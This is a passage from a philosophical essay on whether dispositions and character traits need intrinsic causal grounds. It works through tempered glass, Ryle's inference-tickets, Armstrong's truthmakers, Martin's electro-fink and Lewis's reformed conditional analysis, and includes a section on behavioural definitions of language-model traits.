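# Do dispositions and character need intrinsic grounds, or is evidence of their causal role enough?

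## Dispositions, causal bases and the evidence for them

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances, whether or not those circumstances ever arise. Fragility is the usual example. A fragile vase would break easily if struck, but it may never break. Solubility, flammability and elasticity are also dispositions, and so, on most accounts, are honesty, courage and a bad temper. Aristotle called such properties *dunamis*, and Locke called them powers. Modern philosophers use the word "disposition" largely because of Gilbert Ryle, the British philosopher who wrote *The Concept of Mind* (1949).

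Dispositions puzzle philosophers because an object can have one without ever showing it. Two objects can differ in their dispositions even if they never behave differently, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes as a mysterious way for objects to differ. Some philosophers look for what makes it true that an undropped vase would break in the vase itself, for instance in its atomic structure. Others hold that the claim needs no such backing, and that good evidence of how vases behave, and of what causes that behavior, is enough to call one fragile. The same disagreement arises over people, whom we call honest or cruel based on what they do, and more recently over language models, the AI systems that produce text.

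### Two panes that nobody strikes

Two panes of window glass have the same size, thickness and tint, but one is ordinary annealed glass, which the maker cooled slowly, and the other is toughened (tempered) glass. Both sit in a warehouse for fifty years, where nobody ever strikes them, and then go back into the furnace whole. Although the panes never behaved differently, the annealed one was fragile all along and the toughened one was much less so.

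Ford, who managed fabrication development at the manufacturer AFG Industries, writes in *How is tempered glass made?* that annealed glass breaks at 6,000 pounds per square inch and tempered glass generally at about 24,000. To temper a pane, the factory heats it to about 620 degrees Celsius and then blasts its surfaces with air for a few seconds. The surfaces cool and set much faster than the middle. When the middle cools, it pulls inward against them, which leaves the surfaces in compression and the centre in tension. Ingenia's *Toughened glass* (2016) describes a chemical method with much the same result. The maker dips the glass in molten potassium nitrate, where potassium ions replace the smaller sodium ions near the surface and compress it.

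Glass breaks when the stress near a flaw passes a certain level, according to the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL). A compressed surface helps prevent this by squeezing small flaws together and keeping them from growing.

The panes differ in what they would do if struck and in the state of their surfaces. Nobody in the debate denies either fact. The dispute is over how the two are related and which one a person asserts by calling a pane fragile.

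### The simple conditional analysis

McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, introduces most of the standard vocabulary through the example of a fragile glass. Shattering is the *manifestation*, the response in which the glass's fragility shows itself. Striking the glass triggers this response, and most writers call such a trigger the *stimulus*. The *causal basis* consists of the properties of the glass that help cause it to shatter.

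Everyday disposition words do not fully specify the stimulus and response. Striking may be the obvious stimulus for fragility, but twisting and shaking also count, and a fragile house of cards collapses rather than shatters. Philosophers therefore distinguish conventional disposition words, such as "fragile", from canonical descriptions that state both the stimulus and the response, such as "disposed to break in response to a blow". David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, separates two questions. The first is which stimulus and response a particular word, such as "fragile" or "poisonous", involves. The second is what it is, in general, to be disposed to give a particular response to a particular stimulus. Theories of dispositions mostly address the second question.

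The oldest answer uses a conditional, an "if … then" sentence, but not every conditional will serve. In elementary logic "if something strikes the pane, the pane breaks" counts as true whenever nothing strikes the pane. On that reading both panes in the warehouse are fragile, and so is an anvil that nobody touches. Rudolf Carnap, who in the 1920s and 1930s wanted to define such words in a language of pure observation and logic, avoided this result with a rule that applies only to things somebody has actually tested: if x is put into water, then x is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The rule is silent about a lump of sugar that never gets wet. Carnap accepted the gap, but the two panes fall straight into it, and most of his successors concluded that the conditional has to be a counterfactual one, about what *would* happen. The result is the simple conditional analysis:

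> An object x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M if C were the case.

C stands for the stimulus, identified by the "if" part of the conditional, and M for the manifestation, identified by the other part (Mumford, *Dispositions*, 1998). The annealed pane is disposed to break under a moderate blow because it would break if it received one. Lewis's human example is the irascible man, who would become angry if provoked. Ryle and the American philosophers Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine endorsed the analysis.

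The formula contains nothing about the inside of the pane or the man, which is why all sides start from it. Those who think a pattern of responses is enough try to defend or refine it, and those who think a disposition needs something more begin with what it leaves out. Few now accept it as it stands, because philosophers have described counterexamples, such as a fragile glass packed so well that no blow would break it. Even Lewis, who considers the analysis false, keeps it as a rough generalisation, since fragile things mostly do break when struck.

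### What "intrinsic ground" asks for

Lewis defines a causal basis by imagining that a fragile glass is struck and breaks. Presumably something caused the breaking. The striking was part of the cause, and some property of the glass was another part. That property, which would join with striking to cause breaking, is a causal basis for the glass's fragility. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson give a slightly stricter definition in a 1982 paper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. They require the basis, together with the stimulus, to be sufficient for the manifestation or, if the disposition is probabilistic, for the relevant chance of it.

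In the annealed pane, the basis seems to include small surface flaws and the lack of any compression that would hold them shut. Lewis counts absences as causes, odd as that may seem, because they make a difference to what happens. He adds that different fragile things may have different bases, and that what can serve as a basis depends on the laws of nature. A disposition with no causal basis distinct from itself is a *bare* disposition, and philosophers disagree about whether any exist.

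Nothing so far requires the causal basis to be inside the object. Handfield (2008), in *Unfinkable Dispositions*, describes the traditional notion of a causal basis as that of a property, "not necessarily intrinsic". An *intrinsic* property is one that a thing has in itself, so that any exact duplicate of it would have the property too. An atom-for-atom copy of the toughened pane would have a compressed surface, but it need not stand in a warehouse or have a felt blanket round it. If the blanket would keep an annealed pane whole under a blow, then what makes the difference lies outside the pane. Lewis, however, holds that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature are disposed alike, and that the causal basis of a disposition must therefore be an intrinsic property of its bearer, the thing to which we attribute the disposition.

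Many writers also require the basis to be *categorical*. A categorical property's nature is said not to consist in what its bearer would do. Shape is the clearest case. Ellis and Lierse's *Dispositional Essentialism* (1994) describes such properties as depending only on what a thing is like in itself and implying nothing about how it will behave. "Categorical" concerns what sort of property something is, whereas "intrinsic" concerns where the property is found, though that description can make the two sound synonymous.

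The toughened pane shows how an intrinsic property may not be wholly categorical. The compression of its surface is intrinsic because it lies wholly within the glass, but it is much less clear whether it is categorical. The spacing of the atoms might be, but calling the surface compressed also means that its parts press against one another and would spread if released, which sounds like a disposition. Ellis and Lierse find the same mixed status in crystalline structure, which is categorical only insofar as it concerns how atoms or molecules are arranged in space.

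"Intrinsic ground" therefore has a weaker reading, on which it means a causal basis within the bearer, and a stronger one, on which that basis must also be categorical. Lewis accepts the weaker demand but advises against talk of "categorical bases" altogether, because one might identify a disposition with its causal basis, as the Australian philosopher David Armstrong did. Calling the basis non-dispositional would then imply that dispositions are identical with non-dispositional properties. An argument showing only that the cause of the breaking lies in the glass supports just the weaker demand, which would survive a proof that some property is not categorical.

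### Whether there is a ground, whether we mean one, whether we must know it

People who agree on what the term means may still disagree about "needing a ground" because they are answering different questions. One question is whether a ground exists. For the two panes it does, and engineers can measure it.

Whether the word "fragile" *means* that a ground exists is a question about language, and facts about surface stress do not settle it. U. T. Place's encyclopedia article *Dispositions* discusses the linguistic and factual questions under separate headings. On Place's account, Ryle took "this pane of glass is brittle" to be equivalent to a conditional about what would happen if something struck the pane hard enough, and expressly denied that the sentence also reports a present state that makes the conditional true. Ryle could have accepted all the figures in Ford's article and still held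 this view. Armstrong, C. B. Martin and Place himself all thought that the sentence does report a present state, but they disagreed about what state it is. Armstrong identified the disposition with the microstructure. Place conceded that every disposition depends causally on some structure, but denied that the disposition consists in it. Evidently one can be sure that there is a structure and remain undecided about what part it plays in the meaning of the word.

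Some philosophers also questioned whether mental dispositions have a structural basis at all. Place reports that the Oxford philosopher H. H. Price suggested in 1953 that they might not, and that Ryle, according to Martin, held a similar view.

Whether fragility needs a ground is a separate question from what a person has to know to be justified in calling something fragile. People called glass fragile for centuries before anyone could measure the stress in its surface, and they were surely justified. Having seen many panes break, they might have known that some property was responsible without being able to name it, just as a doctor can know that a fever has a cause without knowing what the cause is. So the fact that they were justified without knowing the ground does not show that there need be no ground. It is equally a mistake to conclude from the existence of a ground that nobody may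 attribute the disposition before finding it.

### Evidence from breaking and evidence from looking inside

When people attribute a disposition, they usually have causal-role evidence, which is evidence of what causes a state and what that state causes. The glass trade gathers this evidence in two ways.

The older way is behavioural. Workers punch a sample pane and look at the pieces, which should be numerous, small and similar in size if the tempering has gone well. Efferz, Schuler and Siebert (2025) report that manufacturers currently break small standardised panes to check both the fracture pattern and the bending strength. Apart from its cost, the method has the drawback of destroying the pane it tests. The result supports a conclusion about other panes only if they resemble the broken one in whatever affects how they break.

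Internal evidence comes from measuring or altering the state of the thing itself. Stress changes how light passes through glass, so an instrument called a polariscope can measure the stress in a pane without harming it. In *Nondestructive Safety Evaluation of Thermally Tempered Glass* (2020), a team of engineers also altered the stress. They heated tempered panels to relax them by different amounts, which produced an unusually wide range of residual stress (the stress that tempering locks into the glass). They measured each panel with a polariscope, broke it, and compared the fragments with the predictions of two existing models. The better model gave suitable predictions for panels with a surface compression above 60 megapascals, which is a little under the 10,000 pounds per square inch that Ford cites as the American federal minimum for tempered glass. Because the team varied the stress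 deliberately, the result is stronger evidence that stress plays a causal role than a comparison of panes that happened to differ would be, though heat may change more in a pane than its stress.

The toughened pane differs from the annealed one in two dispositions. It is harder to break, and it is disposed to crumble into small blunt pieces rather than jagged shards when it does break. The experiment concerned only the second disposition, how the glass breaks up.

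Internal evidence depends on behavioural evidence. A polariscope reading is evidence of how a pane would break only because people have broken panes with known readings. Efferz and colleagues point out that earlier studies had established correlations between readings and fracture only for the standard format, so a reading from a pane of another size may give its stress accurately but predict its fracture with less certainty.

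### From fragility to honesty

A character trait is a lasting disposition of an agent to act, and on many accounts also to think and feel, in ways open to moral assessment. Irascibility comes fairly close to the pattern of the simple analysis, with provocation as the stimulus and anger as the response. Honesty does not, because many kinds of situation call for it and the honest responses have little in common on the surface. One person hands back a banknote after a cashier's mistake, another leaves an answer blank in an exam with no invigilator, a third looks for a tactful way to tell a friend that a manuscript is not very good, and a fourth feels uneasy for a week about something she left out of her tax return.

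Philosophers call a disposition with several pairs of stimulus and manifestation *multi-track*, and most who work on the subject think many ordinary dispositions are like this. Fragility may well be one, since there are many ways to break a glass. If so, it differs from honesty partly in degree. But the tracks of fragility all end in some sort of breakage, whereas it is hard to say what honest responses share without using the word "honest" again. It is also an open empirical question whether one *global* trait covers all these situations or people have only *local* traits, each tied to one narrow kind of situation.

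Traits are also looser than fragility. Place distinguishes capacities, which we describe by an upper limit, from tendencies, which we describe by what is typical. Honesty is a tendency, so an honest person can lie on a bad day and remain honest. The conditional for a trait must therefore describe what the person would usually do, or would do other things being equal, and one observation isn't enough to support or undermine it.

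People also want more from a character trait than a glazier wants from the toughness of a pane. They use traits to predict behaviour, and a good record may be enough for that. They also use traits to explain behaviour, which may take more than a record. In a comedy by Molière, a candidate for a medical degree explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only restates the effect. "She gave the money back because she is honest" can look just as empty, unless honesty is something more than being the sort of person who gives money back. Trust extends to situations nobody has yet observed, including those in which cheating would be safe. People also praise a cashier for honesty, as they would not praise a pane for holding, and they tend to withdraw the praise if they learn that he counted the till correctly only because he had noticed the camera.

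## The view that the pattern of conduct is enough

Defenders of this view hold that a person's honesty consists in the whole pattern of what she does and would do, and that nothing else about her has to be true for her to be honest. A cashier who counts the till correctly because he has noticed the camera may seem to be a counterexample, since his conduct so far is faultless. Defenders reply that when we learn about the camera, we learn that he would steal if somebody switched it off, and that this is also a fact about his conduct, although the conduct has not happened.

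### Ryle's inference-tickets

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle attacked a picture of the mind that he traced to Descartes and called "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine". On that picture, words such as "clever" and "prudent" refer to episodes in a person's inner life that cause their visible behaviour but that only they can observe. Ryle objected that nobody could then check whether he was applying the words correctly to anyone else. Yet teachers, magistrates and parents apply them well enough every day and know how to correct their mistakes. People could also tell prudent conduct from reckless conduct long before Descartes proposed hidden causes for the difference, so they cannot have been judging by those causes.

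To show what the criteria are, he describes a boy learning chess. One permitted move with a knight doesn't show that the boy knows how to play, because he may have made it by accident. But if he normally makes permitted moves, avoids forbidden ones and protests when his opponent breaks the rules, he knows how to play, even if he can't recite a single rule. Similarly, a parrot that squawks "Socrates is mortal" after someone has stated the right premises is not being logical. On this view, a single act is not enough to establish a quality of mind, because two identical acts can belong to very different patterns.

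The fifth chapter of Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* explains how disposition statements work. Saying that a sleeping man knows French means that he would respond sensibly if someone spoke French to him or showed him a French newspaper. We don't withdraw the claim if he fails to do so when drunk or in a panic. Ryle writes that such statements "narrate no incidents" and calls them inference-tickets. Anyone who knows that John Doe knows French can infer "he has made sense of it" from "he has read the telegram", without a further premise about what happened inside him.

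Many of these words, like "honest", are multi-track, meaning that they cover several kinds of action. A solicitor drafts wills, defends clients and witnesses signatures, but he does not also perform a hidden act of "solicitoring". Ryle thought that philosophers who look for an inner act of knowing or believing wrongly assume that there is a hidden act of this kind. People can make the same mistake about traits. *Two Senses of "Why"* describes the temptation to picture a hard-working little man inside the workaholic who keeps him at his desk, and presents Ryle's view as the most direct way to avoid it. On that view, to call someone vain is to assert a set of conditionals about what he would do, for example when he sees a chance to win admiration.

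An opponent will ask how "this wire conducts electricity" could be true of an idle wire unless something were going on in it now. Ryle replies that people often know that a wire conducts without having discovered any such process. Those who postulate a hidden process infer it from the success of ordinary predictions, so they cannot use it to justify those predictions. And if every inference needed a hidden process to justify it, the inference to that process would need a further process to justify it.

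This argument is persuasive about justification, but it is a much weaker reason to think that there is nothing in the wire. Physicists have evidence for the mobile electrons in copper beyond the fact that copper conducts. In the Hall effect, for example, a magnet pushes moving charges to one side of the metal, producing a measurable voltage.

Alston (1971), in *Dispositions and Occurrences*, makes a related criticism by separating the analysis of a concept from the nature of the state it picks out. Suppose that "he believes his boss is coming to dinner" means only a set of conditionals, such as that he will buy Scotch if he wants to please his boss, knows that his boss likes it, and knows that he has none. It does not follow that nothing is going on in him, because the state that satisfies the conditionals may have features that the concept leaves out. Alston thinks Ryle makes this faulty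 inference, for example when he concludes that a skill is not a happening because it is a disposition.

Philosophers disagree about how far Ryle meant to go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* calls the widespread reading of him, as a behaviourist whose best lessons philosophers absorbed long ago, a "fundamental misapprehension". Either way, the claim about meaning survives Alston's criticism, and this view depends on that claim. Defenders of the view can accept that plenty goes on inside an honest person, as long as the word "honest" does not describe it.

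### Whether a generous person must have done something generous

In "Dispositions" (1953), the British philosopher Stuart Hampshire argued that words for character work differently from words like "soluble". Sugar can be soluble without ever getting wet. But to call a man generous, on his account, is to sum up how he has tended to act, so there must be actual incidents to sum up. Ryle accepted something similar for habits, since nobody is a cigarette-smoker unless he sometimes smokes one.

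An exact copy of a generous woman that came into existence this morning would never have given anybody anything, but she would give as freely as the original in every situation. Hampshire's account implies that the copy is not yet generous, whereas the conditional account implies that she is. It seems odd not to call her generous while expecting exactly the same conduct from her as from the original. Hampshire could reply that the case is too strange to show much, and that real people become generous through practice, so someone with no record of giving probably lacks the trait. But then the record would be evidence of generosity, or part of its history, rather than part of what the word means.

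In "The Act Frequency Approach to Personality" (1983), the psychologists David Buss and Kenneth Craik based a method of measurement on the summary idea. On their account, calling Mary arrogant means that over some period she has performed arrogant acts often compared with other people. To find out which acts count towards a trait such as dominance, they asked people to list things done by the most dominant individuals they knew. A separate panel judged how well each act, such as taking charge of a committee meeting, exemplified dominance. Other participants then reported how often they had done these things. In Buss and Craik's earlier work on dominance, the reports agreed best with standard personality questionnaires when they counted only the acts that the panel had judged to be good examples.

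This makes it fairly clear what would count as evidence that Mary is not arrogant. But two people can have the same count and very different traits. The cashier under the camera and an honest colleague may have handed back the same number of banknotes, and a recluse doesn't take charge of meetings because he never attends any. Buss and Craik thought a trend in someone's acts itself needs explaining, and they did not offer their counts as explanations. To tell the two cashiers apart, a defender of the view has to consider what each would do as well as what each has done.

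### A definition for language models

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, give the summary idea a mathematical form. They define a language model's traits by its behavioural tendencies and leave its internal states out. A tester draws contexts *c*, such as questions, from a chosen distribution, and the model produces a response *r* to each with some probability *p*(*r* | *c*). A trait measure *m* is a function that takes a batch of these context–response pairs and returns a score, for instance the percentage of questions the model answers truthfully. A trait is a particular score *s*. Since the batches vary, so do the scores, and the model exhibits the trait consistently to the extent that the mean squared deviation is small:

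> E[(*m* − *s*)²]

A character is a list of such traits. Strictly speaking, a model is therefore truthful only to some degree and on some range of inputs.

A program can be consistent in this sense even if it answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. Its score averages 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of five percentage points on batches of 100 questions and half a point on batches of 10,000. Ward and colleagues do not want to credit a random answerer with a trait because of a lucky score, and their definition does rule out a lucky score of 70 per cent. But on a long enough test, the program almost perfectly exhibits the trait of being 50 per cent truthful.

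Their definition of intention is closer to Ryle's view, because it tests a conditional. A model intends an outcome if the meaning of its response changes when the tester alters the context so that the outcome will happen anyway. For example, a user reports a heart attack and GPT-4 tells him to call an ambulance. When the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 suggests aspirin instead, which counts as evidence that it intended the call.

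The test results are now dated, since they concern GPT-4 and other models from the same period or earlier. In one test, Ward and colleagues repeatedly sampled 100 yes-or-no questions about attitudes to gay people, and GPT-4's score was steadier and less hostile than GPT-3's. In another, they found no clear trend in whether models accepted what followed from their own answers. They acknowledge that question-answering gives limited evidence of what a model believes, and that the consistency might not carry over to other contexts.

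### When a pattern is real

The coin-tossing program has a steady score, but its answers have no pattern. Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) explains the difference using several panels of dots, all made from the same row of black squares but with different amounts of random noise. Dennett argued that a pattern is present if some description of the dots is shorter than a list of every dot. "Five black squares, except for the following errors" is shorter when the errors are few. When the noise reaches half, no description of that kind is shorter than the list. A shorter description exists whether or not anyone has noticed it, so the pattern is real even though it is not an extra thing alongside the dots.

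Dennett thought of beliefs and desires as patterns of this sort, which let us predict a lot of behaviour from a few words. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote his earlier statement that any system whose behaviour we can predict well in this way "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer". They add that Dennett excludes thermometers by requiring that the psychological description explain the system better than describing it as a physical object or an artefact does. One of their own examples is a software character in a simulated town from 2023, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character invited residents and asked what they would like to do there, and little connects these conversations apart from the party.

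Armstrong asks what makes a disposition claim true, and Dennett can point to the pattern, which he considers part of the world. He also accepted that two observers may find different patterns in the same noisy behaviour, making different errors but predicting about equally well, and that there may be no further fact about which of them is right. For example, one friend may describe a woman as proud but occasionally shy, while another describes her as shy but occasionally proud. The lack of a further fact may be tolerable in that case, but it is harder to accept when the observers disagree about whether someone is cruel or clumsy.

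### Schwitzgebel's superficialism

The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel includes more than conduct in the pattern. On his account, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain, having a belief means having a suitable range of dispositions to behave, to enter other mental states and to have conscious experiences. He calls the approach "superficialism" because belief depends on how a person acts and what she experiences rather than on the underlying mechanism. A person may have only some of these dispositions. Schwitzgebel's example is Juliet, who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but is surprised whenever a black student makes a clever remark. He thinks she is an in-between case, and that no hidden state would settle what she really believes.

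For Schwitzgebel, a robot can count as a believer whatever it is made of, but conduct alone will not make it a clear case, because experience is part of the profile. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that on his view an AI system with the right behaviour and the right inner transitions but no experience would be a borderline believer. Ward and colleagues report that Schwitzgebel introduced a term for language models in 2024, "belief*", which covers the behavioural and cognitive dispositions but not the experiences. The behavioural part requires a model to answer consistently when asked directly.

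Conduct also shows what a person believes only if we know what he wants. The man in Alston's example buys Scotch because he wants to please his boss; if he wanted something else, he might hide the bottle. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that many dispositionalists therefore define belief and desire together. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, for instance, holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. He defines desire in terms of belief in the same way. This circle is not vicious if the whole set of beliefs and desires has to fit the whole of a person's conduct. But because the definitions depend on each other, we shouldn't expect a short list of purely physical movements that amounts to believing something, or to being honest.

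### Arguments for stopping at the surface

People rightly called glass brittle before anyone knew its structure. This shows that they could use the word correctly without knowing the structure, but not that the word's meaning is independent of structure. To reach that conclusion, defenders have to add that the way people used the word left no part of its meaning for science to discover. Other words give reason for caution. People drank water for millennia without knowing that it was H₂O, yet many philosophers, following Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, hold that "water" always referred to stuff with that structure, so a different liquid that behaved like water would not be water. If "brittle" worked the same way, something that shattered just like glass but for a different reason would not be brittle.

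Disposition words do not seem to name particular structures, because, as Lewis allowed, things with different structures can share a disposition. A steel spring and a rubber band are both elastic, but the spring recovers because its atoms pull back towards their places, and the rubber mainly because its long molecules have far more ways of being coiled than of being straight. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a similar point about minds. If an advanced species of aliens contacted us, they argue, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs and desires while still being unsure whether their brains had the right structure for conscious experience. Such cases count heavily against any theory on which a disposition word names one particular structure, but they leave open whether each elastic thing must have *some* structure that makes it elastic, which is all Lewis requires.

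The strongest argument for this view concerns discoveries about a person's brain that don't change what she would do. Suppose a colleague has been honest for thirty years, and a brain scan shows that she lacks the region most people use for such decisions and that another region has taken over its function. She would still act as her friends supposed in every situation. It would be absurd for them to conclude that she was never honest. If no discovery of this kind could show that she wasn't honest, then calling her honest does not seem to be a claim about what such discoveries reveal.

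The condition that *nothing* she would do is different is hard to meet, because most discoveries about what lies behind someone's conduct change what we expect of her, as the camera changed what we expect of the cashier. Defenders of the view can agree that those discoveries matter. Critics look for a case where the conduct stays the same and the inside still seems to matter, such as Ned Block's imaginary machine that finds each of its replies in an enormous look-up table. The colleague's case also compares one working brain with another, so it does not show that she could be honest with nothing inside her to account for what she does.

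### The dormitive virtue

If honesty is only a pattern of conduct, it is not obvious how it could explain any of the conduct in the pattern. Saying that someone returned a banknote because she is honest then looks as empty as saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". This is a serious objection to Ryle's view, since he wanted descriptions of people's qualities of mind to explain conduct as well as predict it.

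The usual reply is that Molière's candidate did say something, though not much. A man who falls asleep after taking opium might have done so because the room was warm or the lecture dull. Citing a power of the opium places the cause in the drug rather than in his surroundings. A doctor could test the claim by giving opium to people in cold rooms, or by leaving the man in the warm room without it. "Because she is honest" likewise places the cause in the woman rather than in the camera or the waiting customer. It implies that another person in her place might have kept the money, and that she would probably have returned it in another shop.

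So explanations by disposition give some information, though not much. The reply does raise a difficulty for those who think the pattern is enough, because locating the cause in the opium implies that something about the opium brings on sleep. Ryle's followers can accept this as a fact about opium, which chemists have since confirmed by isolating morphine, and still deny that it is part of what "dormitive" means. Or they can read the explanation more cautiously, as the claim that the man would stay awake without the drug but would still fall asleep in a different room. Experiments can support that claim before anyone knows what in the drug is responsible.

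### Evidence from the psychology of belief

In "Against Dispositionalism" (2018), aimed mainly at Schwitzgebel, Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum argue that a pattern of conduct is far from enough for belief. They hold that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, roughly sentences that the mind stores and works with. On their theory, a state is a belief because it follows the regularities that psychologists find in how people acquire, store and change beliefs. One proposed regularity is that people automatically accept a statement when they understand it and need further effort to reject it. When Daniel Gilbert and colleagues distracted people who were marking statements as false, those people tended later to remember some of the statements as true. A profile of dispositions can include this tendency, but it does not explain why distraction leads people to remember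 false statements as true rather than the reverse.

The same complaint applies to ordinary cases. A man who believes there is beer in the fridge will say so if asked, go to the fridge when he wants a beer, and be surprised if there is none. If the belief just is this set of dispositions, it is puzzling that they come and go together. A single stored representation that causes all of them would explain this.

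Schwitzgebel can accept the experiments and even the stored representations. These may well explain how human beings come to have the dispositions, just as surface compression explains how toughened glass resists a blow. It does not follow that having a belief consists in having such a representation. If the regularities of human psychology were part of what belief is, a visitor from another planet who argued, planned and changed her mind on good evidence might have no beliefs at all because she never accepted a statement before checking it, which is implausible. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can answer that they are investigating a kind of state that psychology has discovered, much as chemists investigate water, and need not defer to what people would say about such a visitor.

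The defence works, but if the stored representation does the causing, then "he went to the fridge because he believed there was beer in it" only indicates that some state of his caused him to go, without naming that state. This is a real loss for belief, since people ordinarily take such explanations to name causes. It matters less for honesty, where the explanation mainly draws attention to the woman rather than the camera.

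## The view that a disposition needs an intrinsic causal basis

If we say that a man went to the fridge because he believed there was beer in it, we seem committed to there being some state of the man that caused him to go, even if we can't identify it. Armstrong thought that we make a similar commitment when we call a thing fragile or a person honest, even if nothing has happened yet that needs explaining.

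### What makes it true that an unstruck pane is fragile

A pane of annealed glass can be fragile for fifty years in a warehouse and never break. Armstrong held that every truth has a *truthmaker*, something in the world that makes it true. Since the pane never breaks, a breaking cannot be what makes it true that the pane is fragile. Armstrong concluded that the truthmaker must be something actual, namely the categorical properties of the glass together with the laws of nature that connect those properties with breaking.

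Armstrong also rejected the idea that the pane's fragility is itself the truthmaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that a power to break would contain, in its own nature, a reference to a breaking that never takes place. He compared this to the doctrine of Alexius Meinong, an Austrian philosopher whom many read as admitting non-existent objects into his theory. On Armstrong's account, "fragile" is only a convenient way of talking about the categorical properties of the glass and what the laws let us infer from them.

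A follower of Ryle can reject the principle that every truth has a truthmaker, and say it is simply true that the pane would have broken under a blow and nothing further has to make it true. This is hard to accept in the case of the two panes. It would be very strange if they differed only in that one would have broken and the other would not.

But the principle supports less than Armstrong concluded from it. It requires something actual, which need not be categorical or even inside the pane. In the doctoral thesis *Dispositions*, Bucknell (2015) objects that Armstrong confuses a disposition with its manifestation. The breaking is merely possible, but the fragility is a property the pane has now, so it could itself be the truthmaker. A truthmaker also need not be part of what a sentence means. "Somebody in this room is left-handed" may be true because of Anna, even if the speaker has never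 heard of her.

### Martin's electro-fink

C. B. Martin's argument bears more directly on meaning, because it attacks the formula meant to define disposition words. He published it in 1994, after it had circulated among philosophers for years. Suppose a "live" wire is one disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. According to the simple conditional analysis, a wire is live if and only if current would flow from it if a conductor touched it. Martin imagined connecting the wire to a machine, the *electro-fink*, that can detect the conductor and switch the wire on or off.

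In one version, the wire is dead and will stay dead as long as nothing touches it, but the machine would make it live as soon as a conductor touched it. Current would therefore flow if a conductor touched the wire, so the conditional is true even though the wire is dead. This shows that the truth of the conditional is not *sufficient* for the disposition.

When the machine runs on its reverse cycle, the wire is live, but if a conductor touched it, it would go dead and no current would flow. So the truth of the conditional is not *necessary* for the disposition either, as Schrenk (2010) also points out in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*. Philosophers now use "fink" for anything that adds or removes a disposition just when the stimulus comes.

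One might object that the reverse cycle works only if the machine cuts the power instantaneously. If it takes any time at all, some current flows first, and the conditional is true after all. But instantaneous causation is so strange that our intuitions about the case may be worthless. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis answers by choosing a manifestation that takes time. Suppose the wire is disposed to deliver enough current, for long enough, to electrocute someone. Then the fink can be an ordinary fast circuit-breaker, which cuts the power before the process is complete.

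A defender of the simple analysis could still say that a wire with a good breaker is not disposed to electrocute anyone. To block this reply, Lewis describes a sorcerer who is fond of a certain fragile glass. The sorcerer has done nothing to the glass, but if anything strikes it, he will cast a spell that toughens it before it can break. The glass is an exact duplicate of others from the same production line, which are fragile. If duplicates under the same laws are disposed alike, then the sorcerer's glass is fragile too, although it would not break if struck.

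This argument depends on the premise about duplicates. Lewis admits that both the premise and the simple analysis are plausible, and that the example forces us to choose between them. He supports his choice with the case of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to bother because he has a very big brother who is neither. If a disposition could have its basis outside its bearer, Willie himself would have the dangerous disposition, but Lewis thinks it clearly belongs to the brother. Other philosophers accept that some dispositions are extrinsic, so they have less reason to give up the simple analysis.

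### Lewis's reformed analysis

Lewis's remedy is to put a causal basis into the definition. In slightly simplified form, his analysis is:

> An object x is disposed to M when C if and only if x has an intrinsic property B such that, if C occurred and x kept B until the process ended, C and B would together cause x to M, with B supplying everything that x itself contributes.

Suppose a wire is live because of an electrical state of the wire itself. In the circuit-breaker example, if someone touched the wire and it stayed in that state, the touch and the state would together cause a dangerous current. The breaker would prevent the wire from staying in that state, but the definition concerns what would happen if it did. The wire therefore correctly counts as live.

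People often suppose things that would not happen. A host, for example, can truly say both that Maria would leave early if she came to the party and that she would miss her train if she came and stayed late.

The dead wire has no electrical state of the required kind, but it has other properties, such as being made of copper, whose electrons can move freely, that would help the current flow once the machine had switched it on. The definition excludes these properties by requiring B to supply everything that x contributes. Being copper would be only part of the wire's contribution, because the current would also depend on the electrical state that the machine adds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler version of the analysis without this requirement and suggests free electrons as the basis of a live wire. But a dead copper wire also has free electrons, so it is hard to see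 why the simpler version would not count it as live.

The example is more complicated in a real house, where a wire conducts only while a generator somewhere keeps up the voltage. Lewis would then probably have to say that the disposition belongs to the whole circuit, just as the danger in Willie's case belongs to his brother.

Lewis's definition of fragility must hold only the property B fixed. He rejects the seemingly simpler definition that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck while keeping the same intrinsic character. A glass whose intrinsic character stayed entirely the same could not bend, vibrate or carry a shock wave, so it would never break.

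Lewis's analysis also implies that a thing can have opposite dispositions. Suppose a glass has one intrinsic property that would help a blow break it, and another that would remove the first as soon as the blow came. Lewis accepts that this glass is disposed to break when struck and also disposed not to break. Sungho Choi, who defends the simple analysis, denies that such a glass is fragile.

Choi's answer seems better for traits of character. An official might have real scruples about bribes that would vanish at the sight of the money because of something in his own temperament. On Lewis's analysis, he is disposed to refuse bribes, since his scruples would make him refuse if he kept them. Most people would simply call him corruptible. If they are right, an inner state that would produce honest conduct is not enough for honesty, because it also matters whether the rest of the person would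 let that state survive.

### Packing material and the Hater of Styrofoam

Holding the basis of a disposition fixed solves the problem of finks, because a fink changes that basis. But if someone struck a well-packed glass, the glass would keep the structure that is the basis of its fragility, and it still would not break, because the packing would absorb the shock. So the glass seems not to meet Lewis's condition, although it is still fragile. The packing is a *mask*, something that blocks the manifestation without removing the disposition. The British philosopher Alexander Bird, who calls masks "antidotes", gives the example of a nuclear pile that is disposed to undergo a chain reaction but does not do so while boron rods absorb the neutrons.

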